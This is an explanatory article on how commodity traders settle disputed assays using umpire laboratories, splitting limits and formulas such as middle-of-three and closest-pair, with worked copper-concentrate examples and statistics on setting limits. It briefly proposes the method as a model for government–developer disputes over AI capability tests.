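# Umpire laboratories and splitting limits: settling disputed measurements in commodity trade and AI capability testing

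## What happens when buyer and seller measure the same cargo differently?

An umpire laboratory is a third laboratory that tests a reserved portion of a cargo when the buyer's and seller's results differ too much. Traders in metal concentrates, bullion, feedstuffs and sugar combine it with a splitting limit, the largest difference at which the parties settle on the average of their two results. The practice is more than a century old, and it lets the buyer and seller agree on a payment without having to trust each other's chemists. A government and an AI developer can have a similar dispute when their tests of what a model can do give different results, and the traders' method is one possible way to settle it.

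A shipment of copper concentrate, which is finely ground ore with most of the waste rock removed, shows how the method works. A smelter buys concentrate for the metal in it, so the price depends on the dry weight, the copper content and the price of copper. The copper price is public. Morningstar's *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026) puts it at $5.4620 a pound, or about $12,040 a tonne, at the end of November 2026. The parties have to measure the weight and copper content of each shipment because the material varies. Sherritt's *Copper Concentrate Indicative Specifications* (2020) gives an average copper content of 29.34% over ten months of one producer's output, with a low of 22.70% and a high of 34.50%. On a cargo of 10,000 dry tonnes, the difference between that low and high is 1,180 tonnes of copper, worth about $14.2 million before the smelter's charges. A difference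 of a tenth of a percentage point in copper content is worth about $120,000.

The seller gains from a high figure and the buyer from a low one. An assay is a laboratory measurement of how much of a substance, such as copper or gold, a material contains. *Unsubstantiated complacency re. the “assay exchange” paradigm* (Esbensen and Vogel, 2023) notes that the seller's own assays travel with the goods but that the parties generally do not rely on them for the final account. The result can matter to a national economy. *Weighing, Sampling, and Analysis for Sales Realisation* (1986), a conference paper on Bougainville Copper, puts the company's 1984 concentrate sales at $335 million, almost half of Papua New Guinea's exports, and adds that measurement losses of up to several percent of the contained copper or gold were common.

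### From the cargo to the invoice

The parties first divide the cargo into lots, each a defined quantity of goods that one set of samples represents. The contract wording in Law Insider's *Weighing, Sampling and Moisture Determination* defines a lot as one week's deliveries. Suppose that the 10,000 tonnes of concentrate make twenty lots of 500 tonnes each. A third party trusted by both sides, such as a surveyor, usually takes the samples, normally at the port of destination, according to Datamine's *Assay Rules*, a guide to sales-management software for mining companies.

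Samplers crush and divide hundreds of tonnes of material in several rounds to get a sample small enough for a chemist to dissolve. *A Text-Book of Assaying* (Beringer and Beringer, 1904) describes an old scheme for lumpy ore. The sampler takes every twentieth shovelful or wagonload from a heap of 1,000 tons, crushes those 50 tons until they contain about as many stones as the first heap did, then takes a twentieth again and repeats the process. After three rounds, an eighth of a ton of coarse powder represents the whole heap, and the assayer eventually tests a few grams of it.

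The sampler then divides the final powder into portions meant to be identical, called the split sample, and seals them. One portion goes to the seller and one to the buyer, and at least one more stays sealed in case an umpire needs it. The wording at Law Insider provides for more samples, with three sealed ones for the seller, one for the buyer, and at least two others that the buyer stores for reserve and for the umpire. It also lets the seller attend the whole operation at its own expense.

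Each side now has its portion assayed. In the electrolytic method that the Beringers introduced at the Rio Tinto Copper Company, the chemist dissolves the weighed material in acid and removes interfering metals where necessary. An electric current then runs through the solution overnight and deposits the copper on a platinum cylinder. The cylinder's gain in weight is the weight of the copper, apart from a trace left in the liquid. The parties then exchange assays, meaning that each tells the other its result. Under Umicore's *Guideline for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024), the refiner and its customer agree on a time and disclose their results simultaneously, by email, in person or by telephone. If the results differ by no more than 0.3 weight percent, they settle on the average.

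Suppose the copper contract has the same limit, and for one lot the seller reports 29.40% copper and the buyer 29.20%. The gap of 0.20 points is within the limit, so they split the difference, and the settlement assay, the final figure on which the buyer pays, is 29.30%. For the next lot the seller again reports 29.40% but the buyer reports 29.00%. This gap exceeds the limit and amounts to two tonnes of copper, worth about $24,000. They may still agree to split the difference. If they do not, the sealed third portion goes to the umpire laboratory, which finds, say, 29.10%. Under the rule that Esbensen and Vogel describe, the middle of the three results becomes the settlement assay, here the umpire's, and the party further from the umpire, here the seller, pays the fee. Other contracts combine the three results differently. Once every lot has its settlement assay, the accountants multiply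 weight by content by price, and a final invoice replaces any provisional one.

### Random error and bias

Two competent laboratories seldom report exactly the same number for portions of the same powder. Repeatability is the spread of results when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the spread when different laboratories test the same material by the same method. It is usually wider because differences in practice between laboratories add to the variation within each one.

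Beringer and Beringer described this problem in the cyanide method for copper. The chemist turns the dissolved copper deep blue with ammonia, adds cyanide solution until the colour vanishes, and calculates the copper from the volume of cyanide used. They wrote that one operator has no difficulty getting duplicates that agree, yet different assayers with no stake in the result get uniformly higher or lower results on the same material. Their experiments suggest how this happens. A copper solution that took 21.5 cubic centimetres of cyanide at 15°C took only 20.8 at 30°C. An assayer who calibrated the cyanide on a cool solution and then tested a concentrate in a warm one would miss about 3% of the copper, reporting roughly 28.3% when the concentrate held 29.3%, and the duplicates would still agree.

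Bias is error that pushes a laboratory's results consistently in one direction, and as the cyanide example shows, it need not involve dishonesty. Random error has no preferred direction, so it tends to average out over many results. The figures below illustrate the difference. The first three columns come from a worked example by Datamine and give the seller's results for six lots, the buyer's results, and the difference between them, in percent. The last column is hypothetical and shows what the difference would be if the seller's laboratory had read 0.15 points higher on every lot.

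| Lot | Seller | Buyer | Difference | Difference with a bias of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.94 | 45.78 | +0.16 | +0.31 |
| 2 | 46.53 | 46.68 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 46.08 | 45.90 | +0.18 | +0.33 |
| 4 | 45.93 | 45.85 | +0.08 | +0.23 |
| 5 | 45.93 | 46.09 | −0.16 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 46.74 | 46.76 | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| Weighted average | 46.19 | 46.18 | +0.01 | +0.16 |

In the original figures, the seller's result is sometimes above the buyer's and sometimes below, and the differences nearly cancel over six lots. Adding more lots would not cancel the bias, which is also hard to see in any single lot. The two laboratories would appear to agree perfectly on lot 2, and with a splitting limit of 0.30 only lots 1 and 3 would go to an umpire. If every lot of the 10,000-tonne copper cargo settled on the average of the two results, a bias of 0.15 points in the seller's favour would move the settlement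 by 0.075 points, or 7.5 tonnes of copper, worth about $90,000.

### Why a quick and final figure

Buyers and sellers rarely want the best possible estimate of the copper in a cargo, which would require taking more samples and sending them to more laboratories. Esbensen and Vogel point out that refining takes much longer than either side wants to wait before closing the account, and that most parties are eager to reach a settlement assay so that payment can follow. The sums at stake in a single lot also limit how much precision is worth buying. If the two assays of a 500-tonne lot differ by exactly 0.30 percentage points, the parties disagree over 1.5 tonnes of copper, and each gives up half of that, worth about $9,000, by accepting the average. A party that considers refusing must weigh what it might win against the delay and the umpire's fee, which Esbensen and Vogel call very expensive.

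Finality is valuable in itself, because neither firm can close its books on a figure that the other may reopen. A Thompson Creek Metals copper concentrate contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Method for Determining Final Analysis Clause in Contracts* makes the mean of the two results "final and binding" when the difference between them is within the splitting limits.

Traders also seem to take comfort in the idea that an overpayment on one cargo will offset an underpayment on another. Esbensen and Vogel attribute this reasoning to the trade and object that nobody measures how large the errors are. The reasoning is fair enough for random error but fails for bias, which favors the same firm for as long as the two keep trading and using the same laboratories.

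The nineteenth-century copper trade paid on a figure that its own assayers knew was too low. The Cornish dry assay smelted a small sample of ore and left some of the copper behind. In Beringer and Beringer's table, an ore with 10% copper assayed at 8¾%, and one with 5% assayed at 4%. Smelters could tolerate this because smelting lost copper too, and the Beringers thought the method had worked very well. It stopped working for poor ores once buyers could extract all the copper with wet chemistry. A buyer of 2% ore then paid for only about two-thirds of the copper he got. An agreed figure can therefore be wrong and still serve both sides, but only while the error bears some steady relation to what the buyer can recover.

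### Early referees and sealed samples

The same textbook, whose original preface dates from 1889, describes the basic procedure. One assayer acted for the buyer of a parcel of copper ore and another for the seller. If they could not agree, a third assayer, the referee, made the final decision. The Beringers complained that a small ring of assayers had monopolised the dry method and held back its improvement, which probably also made it harder to find a referee from outside that group.

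The sealed reserve portion appears in British law at about the same time, though for disputes over wages rather than sales. Some miners' pay depended on the quantity and quality of the ore they sent up, so the company and the miners had opposite interests in the assay. Section 15 of the Stannaries Act 1887 required the company's sampler to divide each sample into three parts when the miners' representative attended. The company kept one part, the miners received another, and the company's purser held the third. The third part was sealed in the representative's presence and assayed if either side asked.

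The ore trade in the United States used umpires, but it also developed public sampling works, where buyer and seller relied on a neutral sampler from the start. Brunton's *A New System of Ore-Sampling* (1885) describes how these works crushed and sampled a seller's ore and sent guaranteed samples to rival smelters, which then bid for it. *Men of Scope*, by the historian Spude (2013), lists umpire work for ore buyers among the jobs of the one or two assayers who stayed in a large mining camp after its boom.

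In August 1916, two small Australian companies wrote the whole arrangement into a contract for crushing tin ore. The High Court of Australia's *Carpathia Tin Mining Co. v. White Crystal Tin Mining Co* (1918) reproduces the agreement, under which White Crystal was to crush Carpathia's ore and recover the tin. A representative of each company would sample the crushed ore and the waste at regular intervals, and they would seal a referee sample with a date and number on it. If they disputed an assay, Carpathia's secretary would send the sealed sample to an independent assayer in Sydney. The companies never needed the referee sample because they agreed on every assay, but they disagreed about what the assays were for.

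### Prices and thresholds

In the copper sale, the price varies continuously with the measurement, so a small error costs a small sum. Averaging the two results is a real compromise because each side gives up half the gap. The tin companies instead used their assays to check a threshold. White Crystal had promised to extract 74% of the tin in the ore, and the assays were to show whether it had.

Commercial contracts often set a charge that rises gradually once a cargo passes a threshold. Under an old example of smelter terms in 911Metallurgist's *Smelting & Refining Terms and Conditions*, the seller pays nothing for the first 0.2 units of arsenic and $20 for each unit above that, a unit being one percent of a ton. If the smelter charges in proportion, a result of 0.21 costs the seller only 20 cents a ton more than a result of 0.20, so there is little reason to fight over which side of the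 threshold a cargo falls on. The tin contract had no such scale. White Crystal met its obligation at 74%, and below that Carpathia could cancel the contract and claim damages.

By the arbitrator's figures, the ore held an estimated 54.38 tons of tin. The agreed assays put the tin lost in the waste at 9.04 tons, which implies that White Crystal had extracted about 83%. But the concentrate it handed over contained only 31.61 tons, or 58%, leaving nearly 14 tons unaccounted for. The arbitrator thought the sampling of the waste was unreliable. On the other hand, the 58% rested on the total weight of the ore, which the companies had estimated by counting truckloads because they had no means of weighing it. Comparing the percentages of tin in the ore and waste hardly depends on that weight. The High Court of Australia held the companies to the comparison they had agreed on, and White Crystal won.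 Splitting the difference would have given about 71%, below the line, and Carpathia would have won the whole case.

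## How do trade contracts turn conflicting results into one number?

Buyers and sellers agree on the arithmetic before they have any results. Their contract fixes when each side reveals its assays, how far apart the two figures may be, which laboratory acts as umpire, and how to combine the umpire's figure with theirs. Applied to the same three results, two common formulas can give answers several tonnes of copper apart on a 10,000-tonne cargo, which changes how much the buyer pays.

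Many mineral contracts are public because mining companies listed in the United States must file important agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Law Insider's *Copper Concentrates Sales Agreement* (2016) reproduces one in which the trading house Louis Dreyfus agreed to buy 40,000 dry tonnes of copper concentrate a year from Terrane Metals, in parcels of 10,000 tonnes. The companies removed the splitting limits from the public copy. Law Insider's *Amended and Restated Offtake Agreement* (2024), under which the Japanese smelting company Dowa buys zinc concentrate from the Los Gatos mine in Mexico, does include its splitting limits.

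### A limit for each element

Buyer and seller compare their results for each element separately, so they may agree on the copper in a lot and still need an umpire for its silver. Under the Louis Dreyfus contract, they compare copper, gold and silver in every lot of about 500 wet tonnes, so one parcel produces twenty or more comparisons for each metal. For impurities such as arsenic, which the trade calls penalty elements, they make a single comparison per element, using a composite sample of the whole parcel.

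Few public contracts show the actual limits. Solaris Resources published limits for its copper concentrate (Law Insider, *Method for Determining Final Analysis*), and Gold Resource published limits for a zinc concentrate (Law Insider, *Assaying*). The table compares some of these with Dowa's. Limits in percent are percentage points of content.

| Element | Solaris (copper concentrate) | Dowa (zinc concentrate) | Gold Resource (zinc concentrate) |
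|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.20% | – | – |
| Zinc | 0.10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Silver | 5 g per tonne | 15 g per tonne | 30 g per tonne |
| Gold | 0.1 g per tonne | – | 0.5 g per tonne |
| Arsenic | 0.10% | 0.05% | – |
| Fluorine | – | 50 parts per million | 50 parts per million |

The limit for zinc is 0.10 percentage points in the copper concentrate, which contains little zinc, and 0.5 points in the zinc concentrates, which are more than half zinc. The Dowa contract also lists the contents the parties expect, so we can see how strict each limit is. They expect 55% to 58% zinc, so a limit of 0.5 points is less than 1% of the zinc present. They expect 300 to 700 grams of silver a tonne, so the 15-gram limit is between 2% and 5% of the silver. They expect 0.1% arsenic and the limit is 0.05 points, so one laboratory could find half as much arsenic as the other and the parties would still average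 the results.

Limits for the same metal also vary between contracts. Gold Resource also sold a copper concentrate, apparently with limits of 0.5 points for copper and 100 grams a tonne for silver, far wider than those of Solaris. These figures are uncertain because Law Insider runs the wording of that contract together with the wording of the zinc contract. Solaris and its buyers agreed to review their limits from time to time, and either side may ask for a change if the limits do not suit the concentrate. This is sensible because the right width depends on how closely laboratories can agree on that material.

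A splitting limit is of little use if the two laboratories use different methods. For gold and silver, the copper contracts of Louis Dreyfus and Solaris both require fire assay corrected for slag loss and cupel absorption. In a fire assay, the chemist melts the sample with lead, which collects the precious metals, then heats the lead in a porous cup called a cupel, which absorbs the lead and leaves a bead of gold and silver. Some precious metal stays in the slag and the cupel. A laboratory that adds this loss back will report more than one that does not, so the parties instruct the umpire to make the same correction.

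### Showing both results at once

In mineral contracts, neither side normally sees the other's result before it commits to its own. Louis Dreyfus and Terrane exchange results simultaneously, by mail, on an agreed date. Solaris and its buyers exchange theirs within 45 days of sealing the samples, and may use a courier or password-protected email attachments. The passwords presumably let both sides send their files before either can open the other's. Each side also hands over the original certificate, signed by the laboratory's chief chemist. Dowa and the mine first tell each other they are ready, then exchange certificates by email or by registered letters that cross in the post.

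A firm that expected a bad result could try to delay the exchange. Under the Louis Dreyfus contract, a party that fails to exchange its results must accept the other party's as conclusive. Solaris and its buyers have the same rule, but a party with a valid reason can ask for more time, and the other must consider the request in good faith. In Gold Resource's contracts, if 45 days pass without an exchange, the party that is ready warns the other, which then has 15 days to respond. After that, the ready party's figures are final, except in cases of fraud or manifest error.

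Precious-metal refiners do not always offer a simultaneous exchange. Umicore offers it only to customers who request it and are approved. A standard customer receives Umicore's assay first and has 15 days to dispute it, and silence counts as acceptance. If the customer objects, Umicore checks its own assay before the customer decides whether to call for an umpire. By then, only the sealed sample can be retested, because the refinery has already processed the rest of the material. These terms are only a guideline until Umicore and the customer agree to them in writing.

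When the gap exceeds the limit, the parties can often still avoid the umpire. Under the terms for Los Gatos lead concentrate in Law Insider's *Assaying*, the buyer and seller must first consult and try to reach an acceptable settlement. Dowa and the mine may agree to average the two results for that lot despite the limit. The Louis Dreyfus contract has no such stage, although the parties can still agree to settle.

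Law Insider's *Glencore Contract No. 025.14.15839-P*, for iron ore, arranges the same steps differently. The parties compare an analysis from the loading port with one from the discharge port. If the difference falls within a band that has both a lower and an upper bound, they average the two results. If the difference is above the band, they negotiate, and if that fails they go to an umpire. The size of the band is confidential.

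### Choosing the umpire and guarding its sample

The parties usually name candidate laboratories in advance, because it would be hard to agree on one during a dispute. The Dowa contract names three, one in the Netherlands and two in or near Liverpool, which take turns, though the parties may agree on another. The lead contract from the same mine names four and rotates them with each lot, so four disputed lots from one ship would go to four laboratories. Gold Resource's contract rotates them with each monthly quota instead. If that month's laboratory reads slightly high, it will do so for every disputed lot in the month's deliveries, whereas with rotation by lot each laboratory would affect fewer of them.

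Large testing companies serve as umpires but also work for buyers and sellers. The Louis Dreyfus contract therefore bars each party from using a laboratory that is currently one of the umpires as its own assayer. If a seller uses its own laboratory, Solaris lets the buyers' agent ask for a recognised third party to certify that the laboratory's procedures meet international standards.

The umpire needs an untouched sample. Louis Dreyfus and Terrane divide each lot's sample into nine equal parts, two each for the seller, the buyer and the receiving smelter, and three for reserve and the umpire. Dowa and the mine divide theirs into six. In the Louis Dreyfus contract, the seller or its representative keeps two sealed reserve samples and sends one by air to the umpire if a dispute arises. The umpire then reports its result to both firms.

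A contract can set a value even when the umpire has no sample to test. Law Insider's *Refining Agreement* (2014) covers doré, bars of unrefined gold and silver, sent from a mine in Mexico to a refiner in Salt Lake City. The customer's assay decides the value if the shipment is lost after sampling, the umpire's sample is also lost, and the two assays differ by more than the limit. The refiner is responsible for the metal at that stage, so it also bears the risk of a missing sample.

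The same agreement keeps a dispute from holding up the whole payment. If the assays agree, the refiner makes the metal available after 15 working days. If a dispute goes to an umpire, the customer still receives an initial settlement on that date, based on 95% of its own estimate of the contents, and the refiner corrects it within one working day of the umpire's result. Concentrate takes longer to settle. Louis Dreyfus and Terrane have 135 days from the date of the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) to settle all the assays in a parcel, including any that need an umpire.

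Besides the umpire, who only measures the sample, both copper contracts provide for a referee. Under the Louis Dreyfus contract, the referee is an independent industry expert who can decide, for instance, whether a port's sampling equipment is good enough. Under the Solaris contract, a referee can decide whether to change the splitting limits.

### Feedingstuffs, sugar and soybean oil

The Grain and Feed Trade Association, or Gafta, publishes standard contracts used across the trade. Its *Sampling Rules No.124* (2025) applies to contracts dated from October 1, 2025. For feedingstuffs, inspectors acting for the buyer and the seller jointly seal four samples of at least three kilograms each for every 5,000 tonnes. Three samples are for analysis and one is for arbitration. Each side normally holds two.

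The analyses take place one after another. One party sends a sample to a laboratory on Gafta's approved list within 14 days of sealing, then sends the other party a copy of the certificate within 14 days of receiving it. A party that misses these deadlines loses any right to claim a price allowance or reject the goods, unless arbitrators decide otherwise. Once the copy arrives, either party has 14 days to ask for a second analysis at another approved laboratory. The mean of the two results is final if they differ by no more than 0.50%. If the difference is larger, either party may ask for a third analysis at a laboratory that both accept. If they cannot agree on a laboratory, Gafta appoints one and charges each party £150.

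Gafta then applies the closest-pair rule, under which the final result is the mean of the two closest results. Suppose the first laboratory finds 46.8% protein in a cargo of soybean meal, the second 46.2% and the third 46.4%. The second and third are closest, so the parties settle on 46.3%. If the third had found 46.5%, halfway between the others, they would have taken the average of all three, which is also 46.5%.

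This calculation treats all three results equally. The laboratories all come from the same approved list, and the parties may end up discarding the third result even though they paid for it to settle the dispute. The parties also know the first result when they decide whether to request a second, and both earlier results when they decide whether to request a third. A mineral trader in a simultaneous exchange reports an assay without this advantage.

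The same procedure covers malting barley. A variant covers feedingstuffs when several buyers share the contents of a ship's hold. The first seller and the receivers agree on two laboratories at the outset and have both analyse the goods. If the results differ by more than 0.50%, the seller has 14 days to ask for a third test. If the seller does not ask, the receivers have 7 days to do so.

Raw sugar traders also use the closest-pair rule, but with a tighter limit. Their contracts price the sugar by polarization, a measure of sucrose content based on how far a solution of the sugar rotates polarized light. Pure sucrose reads 100 degrees. Under ICE Futures U.S.'s *Sugar No. 11 Rules*, which govern deliveries on the exchange's raw sugar futures, the parties average their results if they differ by less than 0.15 degrees. If the difference is 0.15 degrees or more, a third sample goes to an independent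 chemist. Gafta's procedure, by contrast, still averages results that differ by exactly its limit of 0.50%. The two sides' inspection companies choose the chemist, or an exchange committee does if they cannot agree.

The value of a 0.15-degree gap depends on the grade. Between 98 and 99 degrees, the price rises by 1.50% per degree, so the gap is worth about 0.2% of the price. Between 95 and 96 degrees, the current scale deducts 5.50% per degree, so the same gap is worth about 0.8%. The exchange will drop that lower part of the scale starting with the March 2028 delivery month.

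American traders have a simpler rule for crude soybean oil. Under the National Oilseed Processors Association's *Trading Rules for the Purchase and Sale of Soybean Oil* (2019), the price depends partly on the loss, roughly the share of the crude oil that refining removes. The buyer sends its analysis to the seller within ten business days of receiving the sample, and the seller has three business days to reject it. If their figures for the loss differ by no more than 0.3%, they take the average. If the difference is larger, either may send the reserved sample to an official referee chemist, the soybean trade's name for an umpire, and they then use only the chemist's figure.

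Every percentage point of loss above 5% costs the seller 1% of the price, so the largest difference the parties average is worth 0.3% of the price. The price also depends on the oil's colour after refining, but colour has no splitting limit of its own. If the parties' loss results are close enough to average, they also average their colour results, however far apart those are.

### The same three results under four formulas

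Suppose a parcel contains 10,000 dry tonnes of copper concentrate, treated here as one lot to simplify the arithmetic. The seller reports 28.60% copper, the buyer reports 28.20%, and the splitting limit is 0.30 percentage points.

The gap is 0.40 points, or 40 tonnes of copper. If the parties agree to average their results anyway, they settle on 28.40%, which is 2,840 tonnes. Otherwise they send the reserved sample to the umpire. The table below gives the settlement assay and the tonnes of copper on the buyer's invoice, before the smelter's deductions, for umpire results of 28.45% and 28.70%.

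| Formula | Settlement assay | Where traders use it | Umpire finds 28.45% | Umpire finds 28.70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-of-three | Median of the seller's, buyer's and umpire's results | Precious-metal refining at Umicore | 28.45% (2,845.0 t) | 28.60% (2,860.0 t) |
| Mean of umpire and nearer party | If the umpire's result lies between the other two, its mean with the nearer one; if outside, the median | Copper, zinc and lead concentrates | 28.525% (2,852.5 t) | 28.60% (2,860.0 t) |
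| Closest pair | Mean of the two results nearest each other | Feedingstuffs and raw sugar | 28.525% (2,852.5 t) | 28.65% (2,865.0 t) |
| Umpire alone | The umpire's result | Crude soybean oil | 28.45% (2,845.0 t) | 28.70% (2,870.0 t) |

At 28.45%, the umpire's result lies between the other two, 0.15 points from the seller's and 0.25 from the buyer's. Under Umicore's rule, the middle figure becomes the settlement assay, so the parties settle at 28.45%. Under the Louis Dreyfus, Dowa, Gold Resource and Los Gatos lead contracts, they average 28.45% with the seller's 28.60% and get 28.525%. The closest-pair rule gives the same answer as these contracts whenever the umpire's result lies between the parties' results, because it is then closer to each of them than they are to each other.

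The difference between 28.45% and 28.525% is 7.5 tonnes of copper. At the November 2026 price of about $12,040 a tonne, the seller would receive about $90,000 more under the formula that most concentrate contracts use than under the middle-of-three rule. If the umpire's result had been as close to the buyer's as it was to the seller's, the buyer would have gained the same amount.

The umpire's result of 28.70% lies outside the range of the other two. The concentrate contracts now take the middle result, which is the seller's own 28.60%, and Umicore's rule gives the same figure. The closest-pair rule averages the umpire's 28.70% and the seller's 28.60% to get 28.65%, so the seller is credited with more copper than it reported. If the umpire's figure decides alone, the seller gains another 5 tonnes.

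Two of the formulas also produce sudden jumps. In the concentrate contracts, the jump comes at the midpoint between the parties' results, here 28.40%. If the umpire finds 28.41%, the seller's result is nearer and the settlement assay is 28.505%. If the umpire finds 28.39%, the buyer's is nearer and the settlement assay is 28.295%. A 0.02-point change in the umpire's result therefore moves the settlement by 0.21 points, or 21 tonnes of copper, worth about $253,000. Under the middle-of-three rule, the same change would move it by only 2 tonnes.

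The formula leaves little room for a compromise between the parties' figures. With a gap of 0.40 points, the settlement assay is always within 0.10 points of one party's figure, unless the umpire's result falls exactly on the midpoint. Dowa and Gold Resource state that the umpire's figure is then final. The Louis Dreyfus contract has a separate provision for the fee in that case but not for the assay, so the obvious reading is that the parties settle on the midpoint.

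The closest-pair rule also makes the settlement assay jump when the umpire's result is near 29.00%. If the umpire finds 28.99%, that is 0.39 points from the seller's result, just under the 0.40 between seller and buyer, so the settlement assay is the average of the umpire's and seller's results, 28.795%. If the umpire finds 29.01%, the buyer's and seller's results are the closest pair, and the settlement assay is their average, 28.40%, as it would have been without an umpire. The seller loses 39.5 tonnes of copper because the umpire's result was 0.02 points higher. At exactly 29.00%, the three results are evenly spaced. Gafta averages all three and ICE Futures U.S. takes the middle one, so both get 28.60%.

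The splitting limit can matter as much as the formula. With Gold Resource's apparent copper limit of 0.5 points, the seller and buyer in this example would have settled on 28.40% without going to the umpire. That is 12.5 tonnes less copper than at the 28.525% they get in the first case.

Rounding makes a smaller difference. Louis Dreyfus and Terrane round the copper assay to two decimals for the final invoice, but their rounding clause doesn't cover a figure exactly halfway between two values, such as 28.525%. Rounding it up to 28.53% instead of down to 28.52% adds a tonne of copper, worth about $12,000, to the invoice.

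### Who pays for the third analysis

The Louis Dreyfus, Dowa, Gold Resource and lead contracts charge the umpire's fee to the party whose result is further from the umpire's, as do Umicore and the Stillwater refining agreements in Law Insider's *Cost of Umpire Assay*. If the umpire's result is halfway between the parties' results, they split the fee. In the worked example, the buyer pays in both cases because its result is 0.25 points from an umpire result of 28.45% and 0.50 points from one of 28.70%.

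The party whose assay is further from the umpire's pays the umpire's whole fee, however small the difference. If the umpire finds 28.41%, the buyer is 0.21 points away and the seller 0.19, so the buyer pays all of it. Under the formula in the concentrate contracts, that party also loses on the payment for the metal, because its assay is left out of the average. The rule may encourage each side to report carefully, though how much depends on what each expects the other to report.

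Sugar traders share the cost of the third test equally, whatever the chemist finds. In the soybean oil trade, the party that loses the decision pays the referee chemist's fee. The parties share the fee if the referee's result is exactly the mean of their two analyses, or if the referee decides against one party on loss and against the other on colour.

Under Gafta's fertiliser rule, a seller can win a dispute and still have to pay for an analysis. The buyer arranges the first analysis and pays for it if the result entitles the buyer to no price allowance. The seller may then ask for a second analysis, and pays for it if it shows that no allowance is due. The seller presumably gains more from avoiding the allowance than it spends on the laboratory. Gafta's sampling rules for feedingstuffs do not allocate the laboratories' fees, apart from the £150 that each party pays if Gafta has to appoint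 a laboratory.

### When one analysis is enough

Some measurements do not get a second test. Under Gafta's rules, the first moisture test is final if a feedingstuffs contract guarantees a maximum moisture content. This is probably because a sample can dry out or absorb water before a second test. Gafta also requires a moisture-proof container where the contract guarantees moisture.

Copper traders also rely on a single determination of moisture, although it affects the payment directly. Louis Dreyfus and Terrane agree on a person to supervise the weighing, sampling and moisture test, and use the resulting dry weight for the final settlement. An error of one percentage point in the moisture of 11,000 wet tonnes would change the dry weight by 110 tonnes, and the splitting limit for copper would not catch it. At 28.4% copper, those 110 tonnes would contain 31 tonnes of metal, about four times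 the difference between the formulas when the umpire finds 28.45%.

For fertiliser, the second analysis replaces the first. Suppose the buyer's laboratory finds 45.2% nitrogen, and a second analysis, requested by the seller, finds 45.8%. The parties calculate any allowance from 45.8% and ignore the earlier figure, with no splitting limit, average or third test. Only the seller may request the second analysis, but the buyer chooses the independent laboratory for the first.

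Ordinary grain gets one analysis, and Gafta expressly excludes feed grains and feed pulses from its procedure for second and third analyses. A buyer who objects to the result therefore has to go to arbitration instead of asking another laboratory. The seller or its representative holds all three samples in the set: one for the analysis, one for arbitration and a spare.

The parties can also agree from the start that a certificate of quality will be final at loading or at discharge. Neither can then use the arbitration samples to challenge its contents, unless arbitrators or an appeal board decide otherwise. If the final certificate comes from a government or other authority at the port of loading, that authority alone draws the samples, and there may be no arbitration samples to test.

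In the sugar trade, the seller's tests at the loading port normally determine the invoice. Only a buyer that has sent its own inspection company to watch the loading can have a sample analysed separately and average the result with the seller's, or call in a third chemist.

The state-owned Mongolian mine Erdenet uses a single independent assay of each lot instead of rival assays from the buyer and seller. The Mongolian Stock Exchange's *Уул уурхайн бүтээгдэхүүний форвард гэрээний арилжааны зар* (2026) announces a sale of copper concentrate and includes a contract for 8,000 wet tonnes. Under the contract, an independent inspection body samples each lot at the mine's warehouse and assays it, and the buyer and seller accept the result and share the cost of the assay equally. The inspection body keeps two further portions of each sample for a "possible umpire analysis", but the contract has no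 splitting limit and no rule for when either side may request that analysis.

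## How wide should a splitting limit be?

A splitting limit has to be wide enough to cover the ordinary scatter between two competent laboratories. If it is narrower, buyer and seller pay an umpire to settle differences that are only scatter. If it is much wider, they average their results even when one is badly wrong.

The right width depends on how closely laboratories can agree when measuring the material. *Variances in Metal Accounting* (2017), a talk by the consultant Peter Gaylard to the London Bullion Market Association, lists typical limits for a platinum concentrate as 6% of the platinum, 7% of the rhodium and 12% of the gold. On a day's shipment worth $550,000, differences at the limit for every metal would add up to about $35,000, and averaging would cost each side half of that. For unrefined gold bars, the limit can be as tight as 0.10%.

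### From laboratory error to a limit

Suppose two unbiased laboratories assay portions of the same copper concentrate. Each one's results have a standard deviation of *s*, a measure of how far they typically fall from the true copper content. If the laboratories' errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The difference between the two results therefore has a variance of 2*s*² and a standard deviation of *s*√2.

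If the errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the difference is less than 1.96 times its standard deviation 95% of the time. So the limit that 95% of lots will meet is 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or 2.77*s*, which laboratories usually round to 2.8*s*. The 95% is a convention, and traders who wanted to call an umpire for only 1% of lots would need a limit of 3.64*s*.

In Datamine's worked example, seller and buyer differed by up to 0.18 percentage points over six lots. Those differences imply that *s* is about 0.10, which would make the 95% limit 0.28 points, close to the 0.30 in the copper example. The table shows how often results from two such laboratories would differ by more than various limits, both with no bias between them and with one reading 0.15 points higher.

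| Splitting limit (points) | Lots over the limit, no bias | Lots over the limit, bias of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 48% | 68% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.30 | 3.4% | 14.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.50 | under 0.1% | 0.7% |

No width in the table separates biased lots from unbiased ones well. At 0.30, the bias quadruples the number of disputes, but about six in seven biased lots still settle on an average that includes half the bias. Tightening the limit to 0.20 would catch more of the biased lots, but it would also send one lot in six to an umpire when there is no bias.

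The parties can find the bias more cheaply by recording the signed difference between their results on each lot. Over twenty lots, the average difference between unbiased laboratories has a standard deviation of only 0.03 points, so an average of 0.15 would stand out. A splitting limit is better at catching a single large error than a small one that recurs in every lot.

### What replicate assays leave out

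Traders often choose a limit without knowing *s*. Murray's 2021 presentation on gold refining, *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, describes the limit as almost a commercial term. Refiners and customers may copy it from an old contract or tighten it because metal prices have risen, with little thought for the precision the laboratories can achieve.

Requests for tighter limits prompted Forrest, Hinds and Theron to propose a check in *Statistics and Splitting Limits* (2015). They rearranged Student's t-test, which statisticians use to judge whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Their formula gives the smallest difference that would count as significant:

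limit = *t* × *S* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of replicates, or repeat assays, that the two laboratories average, and *S* is the standard deviation of a single replicate, assumed to be the same in both. The multiplier *t* comes from a standard table and is larger when there are few replicates, because *S* is then uncertain. With four replicates on each side, *t* is 2.45 at the 95% level and the square root is 0.71, so the limit is 1.73*S*. If the chemists know *S* from long experience, *t* falls to 1.96, and for one assay each the formula gives 2.77*S*, as before.

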